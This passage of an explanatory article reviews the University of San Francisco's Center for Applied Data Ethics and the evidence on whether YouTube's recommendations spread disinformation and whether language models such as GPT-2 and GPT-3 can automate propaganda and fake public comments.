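# The Center for Applied Data Ethics on Disinformation, Recommendation Algorithms and Language Models

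## The centre, its funding and its work on disinformation

The University of San Francisco opened the Center for Applied Data Ethics (CADE), a teaching and research centre, in August 2019 as part of its Data Institute, which brings together the university's data science programmes. The centre's founding director was Rachel Thomas, a mathematician by training who had worked as a data scientist and software engineer. In 2016 Thomas and Jeremy Howard had founded fast.ai, a non-profit group that teaches deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, through free online courses. Craig Newmark, founder of the classified-advertising site craigslist, funded the centre's first two years through Craig Newmark Philanthropies.

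The centre worked on the misuse of data in general, including biased algorithms, police surveillance and disinformation. The work on disinformation is hard to attribute to one institution, because much of it appeared on the fast.ai website under Thomas's name and some of it is older than the centre.

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive, often through an organised campaign. Misinformation is false material that people pass on without that intent. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a target public believes or does. A recommendation algorithm chooses which video or post a user sees next, as YouTube's does. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word and can therefore write text. GPT-2, which the company OpenAI announced in 2019, is an early example. Thomas, Howard and the centre's guests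 argued between them that recommendation algorithms were already spreading disinformation and that language models would make it cheap to write.

### Talks and courses, 2019–2020

This work began before the centre existed. In May and June 2019, Thomas taught a course on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, to master's students in data science at the university. Howard gave some of the lectures, and fast.ai put the videos online in July. Most of the course was technical, but a unit on ethics covered how disinformation spreads, the risk that convincing machine-written prose might drown out real people, OpenAI's disputed decision to release GPT-2 in stages, and possible remedies such as digital signatures.

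Thomas (2019) announced the centre on the fast.ai blog on 5 August, in *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics*. The centre planned a seminar series, a policy workshop, courses and research fellowships for its first year. Thomas ruled out writing another set of AI ethics principles, saying plenty already existed.

Disinformation first came up in November. In *Concerned about the impacts of data misuse*, Thomas (2019) advertised her own talk on disinformation, to be held on 7 November at the Exploratorium, a San Francisco science museum, and the centre's Tech Policy Workshop on 16 and 17 November. The workshop drew technology employees, activists, graduate students and others, some from as far away as France. According to the centre's blog at the University of San Francisco, participants discussed disinformation as well as criminal justice, surveillance technology and mass atrocity.

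The centre later put ten videos from the workshop online. Two were about disinformation, and Thomas (2020) introduced them in February in *Disinformation*. Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studies abuse of the internet, spoke about how disinformation campaigns spread and how governments might regulate them. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendation system, spoke about its feedback loop, in which the algorithm's choices shape the data it later learns from.

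Thomas then taught essentially the same course in three settings. The first was an evening class for working professionals, scheduled for six Mondays between 27 January and 9 March 2020. From March to May she taught it online to master's students, for whom the university had made data ethics compulsory. On 19 August fast.ai and the Data Institute released a free public version with no prerequisites.

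Disinformation is the first topic in both the master's syllabus and the free course. In *Ethics in Data Science MSDS course*, the outline for the master's students, Thomas explained that starting with two current problems, disinformation and bias, would give the class context and motivation before it turned to ethical theory in the third week. Disinformation was one of six units. The last three covered privacy and surveillance, the economics of Silicon Valley, and "algorithmic colonialism", meaning the harm that can follow when companies from one country deploy technology in many others.

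Thomas also spoke publicly about disinformation as the centre's director. *Rachel Thomas*, her speaker page at the technology-policy think tank ITIF, lists her for a July 2020 discussion called "Can Algorithms Tackle the 'Infodemic'?" "Infodemic" is the World Health Organization's term for the flood of false claims about coronavirus.

### The lesson on disinformation

Thomas's *Syllabus* for the free course introduces the subject through deepfakes (realistic synthetic images or video) used to harass women, false claims about coronavirus, fears for the 2020 US election, and foreign influence operations. It then traces disinformation to technology companies' design choices, bad actors, human psychology and "misaligned financial incentives".

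This is a loose account of causes more than a definition. Thomas calls the coronavirus material "misinformation", yet it appears under the heading of disinformation. The looseness matters for the argument about platforms. If YouTube recommends a conspiracy video by someone who believes it, the algorithm has spread a falsehood, but nobody has run a campaign to deceive. Evidence that an algorithm promotes false videos therefore does not by itself show that it serves propagandists.

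The readings cover the four causes unevenly. In the notes to *Lesson 1*, Thomas recommends Chaslot's essay *How Algorithms Can Learn to Discredit the Media*, which deals with design. Two readings deal with bad actors. One is Rachelle Hampton's history of a 2014 case of fraudulent accounts and coordinated manipulation, whose techniques later campaigns widely adopted. The other is *Mediating Consent* by DiResta, who had led one of the two teams that analysed data on Russian interference in the 2016 election for the Senate Intelligence Committee.

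The practical item on the required list is Will Oremus's article on spotting coronavirus misinformation. It describes Mike Caulfield's methods, which resemble those of professional fact-checkers and contradict the research habits that many people learned at school. The last required reading is a general introduction to ethics. The readings cover psychology less thoroughly, and the closest is an optional paper by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues on reducing the spread of misinformation. The course mostly leaves the subject of money to the fifth lesson, where students read about the industry's reliance on metrics and venture capital's preference for very fast growth.

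In a note next to Chaslot's essay, Thomas referred students to the researcher Rebecca Lewis for a "counter view" on the role of recommendation systems. The master's syllabus lists Lewis's study of reactionary YouTube creators as optional and Chaslot's essay as required, so a student who completed only the required reading would have seen one side of the dispute.

The ethics course's readings include a good deal about YouTube and Russian campaigns but very little about language models or machine-written propaganda. The course covered language models in an optional lab, carried over from the 2019 language course, for students who could code.

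That balance fits how Thomas described the centre's purpose. During a lecture in spring 2020, a listener asked whether AI ethics was a rich-country concern compared with war and poverty. In *Ethics for Data Science*, Thomas replied that whether computers might one day be sentient was "not my focus at all", and that the centre's mission was to ask how people were being harmed now. Her examples were Facebook's part in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, lynchings in India after false rumours on WhatsApp, and WhatsApp's role in elections in Brazil and the Philippines. In *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course, is essential for all working*, Thomas (2020) used the same criterion to choose topics, which had to be "causing real harm right now".

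Platforms easily met the test of present harm. Propaganda from language models fit that focus less well because it was partly a forecast. In 2019, Thomas's language course had presented it as something such models might do.

### The Newmark gifts

The centre opened before its funding was announced. BigDATAwire's *USF Launches Data Ethics Center* (2019) reported on 7 August that the centre would rely on donations from individuals, not companies. Five days later the University of San Francisco (2019) announced a $750,000 gift from Craig Newmark Philanthropies for the first year, and an update at the top of Thomas's launch post now mentions it. Thomas therefore published the centre's agenda before the gift was public, but talks with Newmark may well have been under way by then, so this is only weak evidence that Thomas set the agenda independently.

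In the press release, Thomas listed serious problems: unjust bias, surveillance and the loss of privacy, the spread of disinformation, the amplification of conspiracy theories, predictive policing, and technology companies' lack of accountability. Newmark said in the same release that building ethics into technology "requires building and engaging diverse teams".

The second gift, of $500,000, followed in July 2020. In the announcement, University of San Francisco's *Craig Newmark Philanthropies Renews Support for Center for Applied Data Ethics* (2020), Newmark said that data can improve people's lives or work against them, and that "we rely on groups like CADE to set our moral compass". The university listed achievements from the first year, including long-term projects with Airbnb and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, and 23 full fellowships to workshops and courses, which it presented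 as support for underrepresented students and researchers. The release mentions the workshop but not its talks on disinformation, and the word "disinformation" does not appear in it.

Both releases end with the same description of the philanthropy's interests, which include trustworthy journalism, voter protection, gender diversity in technology, and veterans and military families. A donor with those interests could reasonably care about disinformation, since it bears on journalism and voting, though the university explained the match differently. On its page about the Craig Newmark Fund for Data Ethics, University of San Francisco's *Research, Projects & Publications*, it tied the centre to Newmark's priorities of a trustworthy press and access for women in technology. In *Every Link Matters*, an article from the university's fundraising office, Kennedy put Newmark's giving to the university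 at over $4.6 million in a decade. Kennedy described these gifts mainly in terms of veterans, public service and women in computing, and mentioned the fight against misinformation as something Newmark supports alongside them.

Newmark funded work on disinformation much more directly at Stanford. On 25 July 2019, less than three weeks before the first San Francisco gift became public, Craig Newmark Philanthropies' *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time* (2019) announced $5 million for DiResta's group there, four times the total of the two CADE gifts. Newmark praised its "mission-critical work to grapple with disinformation". The Observatory's early goals included advising Congress and the large technology firms on protecting the 2020 election. DiResta, its first research manager, also spoke at the San Francisco workshop that November.

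No published document makes work on disinformation a condition of either gift to the centre. A private grant agreement could contain other terms, but there is no sign of any in the public statements of the university or the philanthropy. According to those statements, Newmark paid for data ethics, with an emphasis on who gets to practise it. The scholarships and open courses closely match those aims. The lesson and talks on disinformation are compatible with them, but there was no public promise about that work.

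The research fellowships point the same way. The call for applicants in November 2019 named disinformation first among the suitable fields, ahead of surveillance, bias and technology policy. The three people appointed worked on other things, as Thomas (2020), in *Introducing the first cohort of USF CADE Data Ethics Research Fellows*, made clear:

- Ali Alkhatib, trained in computer science and anthropology, studied how people relate to AI and had written on gig work and on algorithms that make decisions about individuals.
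- Razvan Amironesei, a political philosopher, was tracing the history of datasets and how bias enters them, and also worked on privacy and cybersecurity.
- Nana Young, a bioethicist, was interested in algorithmic justice, online harm to vulnerable groups, and AI for development in poorer countries.

Young's interest in online harm comes closest to disinformation, though the two are only loosely related. The centre's first seminar speakers had also dealt with other subjects, mainly facial recognition and what social science can teach technologists. So the centre contributed on disinformation by teaching and by giving outside experts a platform, and had no research programme on the subject.

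### After Thomas

Thomas had left by July 2021, when a notice for a talk in Brisbane, University of Queensland's *Fairness, Interpretability, & Diverse Datasets Are Not Enough* (2021), described her as the centre's former founding director. She became a professor of practice at Queensland University of Technology and, according to her *About* page, has since moved on to a master's degree in microbiology and immunology. Alkhatib took over as director. In 2023 the university renamed the centre the Center for AI & Data Ethics because of the growing prominence of AI, according to University of San Francisco's *Who We Are*. The current director is Robert Clements, a statistician who joined the university in 2022. The centre was still active in 2026. Its home page, University of San Francisco's *Center for AI & Data Ethics (CAIDE)*, lists its main themes as bias, human-AI interaction, explainable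 AI, privacy, regulation and AI for social good, and gives "the proliferation of misinformation" as one example of the issues it addresses. The master's students still have to take an ethics course. A certificate course at the University of San Francisco has replaced the evening classes. Its participants analyse a criminal-justice algorithm, try to break a generative AI model and sit on a mock ethics review board. The listed topics do not include disinformation, which used to be the first topic on the syllabus.

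## Do recommendation algorithms spread disinformation?

Thomas believed that recommendation algorithms spread disinformation, and that they could do so without anyone at YouTube intending it. The argument starts from the observation in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) that most AI systems optimise a number that is only a proxy for what people care about. Google used watch time to measure whether people were happy with YouTube, reasoning in a 2012 blog post that people who watched more must be happier with what they had found.

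Thomas expanded the post into a paper with David Uminsky, who directed the university's Data Institute. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) connected the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975. Central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that used to move with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down once they did. Similarly, after the government set targets for emergency waiting times in English hospitals in the 2000s, some hospitals left patients queuing in ambulances, where the wait did not count. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients said so in a survey. Thomas and Uminsky argued that machine learning makes the danger worse because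 training a model means adjusting it to minimize some measure of error, so the measure is the target from the start.

### From watch time to conspiracy videos

Chaslot, the former YouTube engineer, explained how recommendation algorithms can spread disinformation. People who come to believe that the rest of the media is lying have less reason to look elsewhere, so they spend more time on YouTube. A system that maximises watch time will therefore tend to promote videos with that message, even though no one programmed it to look for them.

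This could happen even when most people would rather watch something else. In an example with invented numbers, YouTube first offers a news report and a conspiracy video 1,000 times each.

| Invented figures | News report | Conspiracy video |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who click | 10% | 4% |
| Average minutes watched after a click | 4 | 25 |
| Expected minutes per offer | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Clicks in round one (1,000 offers each) | 100 | 40 |
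| Offers in round two | 200 | 1,800 |
| Clicks in round two | 20 | 72 |

In the first round, the conspiracy video gets fewer than half as many clicks as the other video, but two and a half times as much viewing time per recommendation. The system therefore gives it nine places out of ten in the second round, where it also gets more clicks, 72 against 20. Anyone who looked only at those clicks would conclude that it was the more popular video, even though viewers' tastes have not changed. In the 2020 ethics lecture, Thomas suggested that any recommendation system could be susceptible to this feedback loop.

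This argument depends on the 25-minute figure. If conspiracy videos held people no longer than news reports do, the system would recommend the news report, and YouTube has disputed that conspiracy videos hold people longer.

Platforms attract people who cheat with fake clicks, fake reviews and fake followers, and Thomas and Uminsky thought it almost inevitable that someone would game any metric with enough power. A propagandist can work out what a recommendation algorithm rewards and use that to spread disinformation. Thomas and Uminsky recommended keeping metrics but using several at once, because they are harder to game together, and checking them against accounts from the people affected.

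### Chaslot's data

Chaslot wrote software that searched YouTube for a phrase, recorded the top "Up Next" recommendation, moved to that video, and repeated the process thousands of times. It had no viewing history, so the results did not reflect any user's tastes. Between August and November 2016 it collected 8,000 videos, half starting from searches for "Clinton" and half from searches for "Trump". Journalists at the Guardian found a tilt of about six to one against Hillary Clinton, whichever name the search had used. Many of the videos made wild false claims, such as that Clinton had syphilis or was involved in murders.

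This is decent evidence of what YouTube recommended to a user with no viewing history in 2016, but weaker evidence that the algorithm was biased, because there is no baseline. If most videos about Clinton on YouTube that autumn were hostile to her, a neutral algorithm would also have recommended mostly hostile ones. Real users also don't always follow the top suggestion.

In one week of April 2019, Chaslot collected another 84,695 videos and plotted each one's views against the number of channels from which YouTube recommended it. The clear outlier was a report by Russia Today (RT), the Russian state broadcaster, on the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Thomas wrote that the chart "strongly suggests" RT had gamed the algorithm in some way. The video had only about 55,000 views, a figure that appears in the later paper but not in the blog post. Chaslot worried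 that Russian viewpoints were gradually reaching more people, but one video with so few views is little evidence of that. The chart also can't show whether RT gamed the algorithm or YouTube simply matched a video on a major news story with the many channels covering it.

Chaslot's talk at the centre's workshop in November 2019 emphasised the role of people more. According to Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* (2020), a summary of the talk, Chaslot had raised concerns inside YouTube, but colleagues showed little interest because they feared that watch time would fall. Creators saw which videos did well and made more like them. Flat-earthers and anti-vaccine campaigners did especially well because they were active communities that worked hard on their videos. In introducing the talk, Thomas added that experiments cost propagandists very little, that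 harmful videos spread faster than anyone removes them, and that platforms invest less in languages other than English.

Chaslot also complained that YouTube enforced its policies separately from the system that maximises engagement, and wanted one system to optimise for both. That system could use richer signals, such as the reasons people give when they report a video. But YouTube has little reason to collect them, because doing so would interrupt the viewing it depends on.

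### YouTube's denial and the 70% figure

Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, answered such criticism in a New York Times interview in early 2019. He denied that extreme videos produce more engagement or watch time than others. He said that the recommendation system did not use extremity as a signal, and that users might click from one extreme video to another but would not inevitably do so.

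Thomas replied on the fast.ai blog that a system can be biased on a variable it never receives. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, has no input for race, yet its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. This example refutes Mohan's argument about signals, but it shows only that YouTube's system could favour extreme videos. Thomas also asked YouTube to publish any data it had on watch time. Google had earlier promised a rebuttal of Chaslot's research and had not produced one after more than a year, which Thomas took as a sign that the company was lying. That is weak evidence, because companies have many reasons for not publishing things.

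Some independent evidence on watch time partly supports Thomas. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) tracked the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found that viewers engaged more with far-right channels, and with channels defined by opposition to progressive politics, than with other political channels. The median time spent on a far-right video rose from two minutes to three. This may reflect a devoted audience more than the videos themselves, but it fits poorly with Mohan's flat denial.

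Thomas's other main reply is weaker. Mohan had once said that recommendations drive 70% of the time people spend on YouTube. Thomas treated all of this as autoplay, the feature that starts the top recommendation when a video ends, and argued that in most cases videos begin "without any clicking required". But the 70% also includes time spent on videos that people chose by clicking recommendations on the homepage or beside the video. Thomas gave no figure for autoplay alone. The 70% figure seems easy to misread, since the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary says that automated systems themselves watch about 70% of the videos.

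The error matters because the dispute with Mohan was about choice. Someone who clicks on a suggestion has chosen it, even if YouTube selected the options. The 70% figure also doesn't measure influence. It includes the latest videos from viewers' favourite channels, which they might have looked up anyway, and it covers music and cookery as well as conspiracy theories. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that news of every kind made up 11% of viewing.

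### Supply and demand

The main rival account gives more weight to creators and their audience than to the algorithm. In *Right-Wing YouTube*, Munger and Phillips (2022) argued that YouTube matters mostly because it made political video cheap to produce and easy to sell. One person with a webcam can make an hour of video in an hour. Fans pay creators directly, through donations during live streams or monthly pledges, and the psychologist Jordan Peterson at one point made over $33,000 a month this way. The audience is people with grievances, weak social ties and many hours to watch or listen, some of them at work with headphones on. The algorithm helps creators and viewers find each other. By Munger and Phillips's count, viewing of extreme-right videos had been falling since mid-2017, well before YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019 to demote them.

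The falling numbers are evidence against the claim that the algorithm was steadily converting viewers, but they don't disprove it. Mainstream conservatives were moving onto YouTube in the same years and may have drawn viewers away while the algorithm brought others in.

In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger questioned the algorithm's power using the story of Caleb, a young man drawn into far-right politics by YouTube videos and featured in a New York Times podcast. Caleb started with a recommended video by a popular far-right creator, and Munger asked how different the algorithm would have to be for him never to come across someone that popular. Cable news just runs one programme after another and still keeps its viewers. Munger conceded that the algorithm "accelerates certain trends". Between about 2013 and 2017, far-right creators had few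 left-wing rivals with the same internet style, so anyone who liked that style was bound to get far-right suggestions. Thomas could accept most of this, since an algorithm that matches people to a lopsided supply of videos will spread whatever there is.

Rebecca Lewis, whom Thomas's course notes named as a counter-view, also looked beyond the algorithm for an explanation. Lewis described a network of creators who appear on each other's programmes, and the Columbia Journalism Review quoted Lewis's argument that this lets audiences encounter and gradually come to trust more extreme positions. Lewis's later essay, *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* (2020), was not a defence of the company, as its title makes clear. The newest work, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), combines the two accounts, treating extremism as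 a product of what people watch and what creators make, with the platform's incentives acting on both.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "spread", which can mean that an algorithm favours certain videos, shows them to people who were not looking for them, or changes what people believe. The question is also hard to answer because nearly all the research classifies videos by political position rather than by whether they are true.

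### Does the algorithm favour such videos?

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, classified 816 political channels, nearly all with more than 10,000 subscribers, and collected the recommendations that YouTube showed beside their videos to an anonymous visitor. From these they estimated how many recommendations led from each kind of channel to the others. On balance, recommendations led viewers towards mainstream media. Conspiracy channels were the most disadvantaged. Their viewers received 5.5 million more recommendations for partisan right-wing channels, a group that includes Fox News, than viewers of those channels received for conspiracy channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube's algorithm discourages people from visiting extremist channels. They found partial support for only one common charge against it, that recommendations keep viewers among similar channels.

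McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, objected that these results cover only users with no viewing history. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Chaslot's crawls. Chaslot's 2016 crawls and the 2019 study both ignored viewing history, yet they gave opposite impressions. YouTube's changes of January 2019 could explain the difference, as could the choice of starting points, since Chaslot began from searches for two candidates in a bitter election.

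Another problem is that Ledwich and Zaitsev's finding about conspiracy channels doesn't cover RT, the state propaganda broadcaster that stood out in Chaslot's chart. They placed RT among their "unclassified" channels, together with educational ones such as TED.

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, gathered over two million recommendations between May and July 2019. They simulated a viewer who follows five random recommendations in a row, starting from "alt-lite" channels, whose hosts disown white supremacy but flirt with its ideas. The simulated viewer came across an openly white-supremacist "alt-right" channel about once in 25 attempts through YouTube's list of related channels, and about once in 2,000 through video recommendations, the kind that autoplay uses. Thomas and Uminsky cite this study when they write that YouTube's algorithm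 promoted white supremacy. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had no data on personalised recommendations or on earlier years, and said they could not make bold claims about the algorithm's role.

YouTube may also be a poor guide to other platforms. Munger thought that the algorithm was far more central to TikTok, which chooses almost everything its users see. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) describes 567 week-long experiments over 27 weeks, using automated accounts that posed as young voters in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts first watched videos of one political leaning and then whatever TikTok recommended. The recommendations favored Republican content, but that does not make them disinformation.

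### Does it bring in new viewers?

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also tracked people through more than 72 million comments on 349 channels. Of those who commented on alt-right videos in 2018, roughly 40% had earlier commented only on milder channels, those of the alt-lite or the "Intellectual Dark Web" (a loose group of academics and podcasters known for arguing about race and gender). No more than 6% had started out on ordinary media channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev replied that very few viewers comment, and that some commenters only want to provoke. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had checked 900 comments and found only five that criticised the video, so mass trolling is unlikely. People were moving towards the extreme, but comments can't show why, and Lewis's network of guest appearances would produce the same pattern.

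The browsing data from Hosseinmardi and colleagues are better suited to the question, and they include the years before YouTube's changes. Far-right videos took up 0.17% of viewing time in 2016 and 0.30% in 2019, while the number of regular far-right viewers fell slightly after a peak in late 2016, so a small group was watching more. Within a single sitting, people did not drift towards more extreme videos. They arrived at far-right videos by many routes, only some of which could have been recommendations, and they also visited far-right sites elsewhere on the web. This is the best evidence against the "rabbit hole", the idea that YouTube gradually leads people to more and more extreme videos. It is not conclusive, because the data cover only desktop browsing and show what people watched but not what YouTube offered them.

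Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the algorithm's effect from users' own choices in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of them far-right viewers, and ran four automated accounts for each person. All four first watched the same 60 videos from the person's history, so that YouTube's recommendations would start from the same data. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations: one chose the top sidebar suggestion, one a random sidebar suggestion, and one a random homepage suggestion. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When an account switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions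 almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but persisted longer on the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the real person and the bots that person's "preference", but the person had already been using YouTube's recommendations for years, which may have helped form the preference. Another limitation is that the histories date from 2021 and 2022.

That last limit affects much of this research. YouTube changed its system in 2019, after the period that worried Chaslot and Thomas most, so finding no problem in 2020 or 2022 doesn't show that the 2016 algorithm had none. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), by Chen and colleagues, has the same limit because it uses viewing data from 2020. They found that people reached extremist channels mainly because they sought them out, often through subscriptions or links from other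 sites, and that these people tended to score high on racial or gender resentment. Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023), a blog post on what appears to be the same study, reports that 6% of the 1,181 participants watched extremist videos.

Ballard (2023), in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem*, found Chen's numbers less reassuring, because about half of the recommendations beside harmful videos still led to other harmful videos. YouTube may have stopped showing such material to the general public and now shows it to the people most likely to believe it. Ballard had helped the congressional committee on the attack of 6 January 2021 to find YouTube creators who promoted the insurrection, and such organisers need committed followers more than casual viewers. Ballard also pointed out that researchers mostly label English-language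 channels about American politics, so hardly anyone has checked what YouTube recommends in other languages or on other subjects.

### Does it change beliefs?

To learn how recommendations affect people, researchers have to change what people see and then question them. The early results were mostly null. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes 2023 experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, or fewer reshared posts, did not make their attitudes less polarised. For YouTube, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites a paper titled *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. That result covers only short-term exposure, while the feared process takes months or years.

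More recent experiments have found that ranking can affect polarisation. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that hostility between political camps rose when researchers moved posts full of partisan animosity up people's feeds, and fell when they moved them down. In the paper's own controlled experiment, a ranking that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to more extreme material. This is close to the loop Thomas described, though the setting was artificial.

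*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on the real feeds of consenting users, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Polarisation fell without a loss of engagement. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (August 2026) still described the results of such experiments as mixed. This may be because the experiments that found no effect changed whose posts or what kind of posts people saw, while several that found an effect targeted hostile material directly.

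Even the positive results concern hostility between political camps. Someone can dislike the other party less and still believe false claims about vaccines. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* came closest to measuring what people believe. Political knowledge was one of its ten main outcomes, and the new rankings had no statistically significant effect on it.

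## Would language models automate propaganda?

Thomas also warned that language models, unlike YouTube's recommendation algorithm, would create material themselves, in amounts that could drown out real people or manipulate public opinion. This warning was already part of the 2019 language course.

Thomas gave a fuller version in the spring 2020 ethics lecture, showing students a Reddit argument about the US defence budget and asking which forum it came from. They guessed several ordinary forums, but GPT-2 had written every comment, for a forum openly labelled as GPT-2 output. Thomas saw a "real and imminent risk" that fake participants would overwhelm online discussion.

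One danger was manipulation. Thomas argued that people form opinions through discussion, following their own group and reacting against its rivals. On that view, a faked conversation could shift opinion even if no single comment was persuasive. Another danger was that real people would go unheard. Thomas relayed the idea that drowning people out is a new form of censorship, one that works without forbidding anyone to speak, and admitted having no good solution. Howard, who was helping with the lecture, asked students how they would prove that 75% of the people on the course forum weren't bots.

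The lecture came before GPT-3, and the centre's warnings concern GPT-2 and language models in general.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and picks one partly at random, so the same prompt produces different text each time. Someone who wants 10,000 letters against a regulation can write one prompt and run it 10,000 times, for very little money per letter. The letters need not share any sentences, so software that looks for duplicates won't flag them.

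### The fake comments on net neutrality

Thomas's main example predates such models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster access to them. The public sent in more than 22 million comments.

Jeff Kao, later a data journalist at ProPublica, analysed the comments in HackerNoon's *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017). After removing exact copies, Kao had 2,955,182 different texts. Kao then converted each text into a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its words, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and used software to find nearly 150 clusters. Fewer than 800,000 comments, or 3–4% of the total, had no duplicate and fell into no cluster. Many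 of the rest came from ordinary letter-writing campaigns, where supporters send in a text that someone else has drafted.

Unlike the other clusters, one consisted of 1.3 million comments against net neutrality that were almost all worded differently but had the same tone and meaning. A program had built each sentence by choosing one of several near-synonyms for each slot. For instance, where one comment had "Washington bureaucrats", another had "so-called experts". In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss calculated that one such sentence, with eight slots and three options for each, had 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Two such sentences would give about 43 million combinations.

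That was enough variety to get past a search for exact duplicates. But the order of the slots never changed, so once clustering had grouped the comments, Kao could match them all to the same template. Thomas told students that the campaign would be "virtually impossible to catch" if someone ran it with a sophisticated language model, because the comments would not share a template. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* made the same point about GPT-2. The FCC campaign was detectable because of its format, and paying people to write varied comments was slow and expensive, but a model could produce many varied comments.

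Thomas was right about the template but overstated the conclusion, because the wording was only one clue. Pew Research Center (2017) found nine occasions when more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. Better prose would not hide that timing, although a more careful sender could spread the comments out. Clustering by meaning could still group machine-written comments that argue the same case, but it wouldn't show that they were fake, since real supporters of a cause also repeat each other's arguments.

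Kao also read a random sample of 1,000 of the 800,000 unclustered comments and found three that clearly favoured repeal. Thomas repeated the finding that more than 99% of the truly unique comments wanted to keep net neutrality. This is good evidence about people who cared enough to write their own comment, but much weaker evidence about the public as a whole.

The New York Attorney General's investigation later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake and that they came from both sides (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality, and an unidentified source added another 1.6 million in favour of it. Kao had mentioned suspicious campaigns on all sides, but Thomas's lecture described only the one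 for repeal. Weiss wrote that fake comments had reversed apparent public opinion, which is hard to maintain if slightly more than half of the fake comments supported net neutrality.

It is also unclear whether the fakes affected the decision. According to the industry's internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, and the commission voted for it three to two. But Marcum and Paine, who had both handled public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Kao complained at the time that the FCC majority was using the irregularities as a reason to disregard public opinion altogether. If so, the fakes drowned out the real commenters, as Thomas described, without persuading anyone.

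### Experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Weiss tested whether a language model could do the same job. In October 2019 the federal government was taking comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, gave it earlier public comments to work from, and wrote a program to submit the results. Over four days the program sent 1,001 comments, 55% of the 1,810 that the website received. Many raised relevant points about coverage and costs, and some included invented personal experience. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew the comments.

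Weiss also asked 108 people, recruited online and trained on easier examples, to say whether a person or a bot had written each comment. They classified the GPT-2 comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The participants were not agency staff, and public comments are easy to imitate because they are short and often clumsy. Even so, the experiment largely settled the narrow question of whether a machine could write a passable comment, using a model that was already weak for its time. Schneier (2021), in *Grassroots Bot Campaigns Are Coming*, warned that GPT-3 would make it trivially easy to write such comments in large numbers, each with its own style and examples.

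In 2019, a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist writing, and the models produced new propaganda for each ideology. A year later, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the same institute found that GPT-3 could do the same without extra training, given a few examples in the prompt. Neither study measured whether anyone would believe what the models wrote.

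In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Sarah Kreps and colleagues showed people GPT-2 stories about immigration in versions linked to different news outlets, some with a disclaimer about AI. The disclaimer lowered Democrats' opinion of the Huffington Post version, but made no difference for the Fox News version because they already gave it so little credit. None of the stories changed readers' attitudes to immigration, though readers could find them credible.

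Georgetown University's study of GPT-3 found instead that the model worked best with a person choosing and editing its output. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and colleagues tested it on six propaganda tasks, such as rewriting a news story to fit a slant and writing messages to set groups against each other. In one survey, people read five short GPT-3 messages that researchers had selected, and the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled.

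The topics probably explain much of the difference. Most Americans had firm views on immigration, and far fewer had thought about sanctions on China. The Georgetown researchers had also selected the better messages. Readers in both studies had agreed to take part and were given the text, whereas a real propagandist has to find an audience.

### Is writing the hard part?

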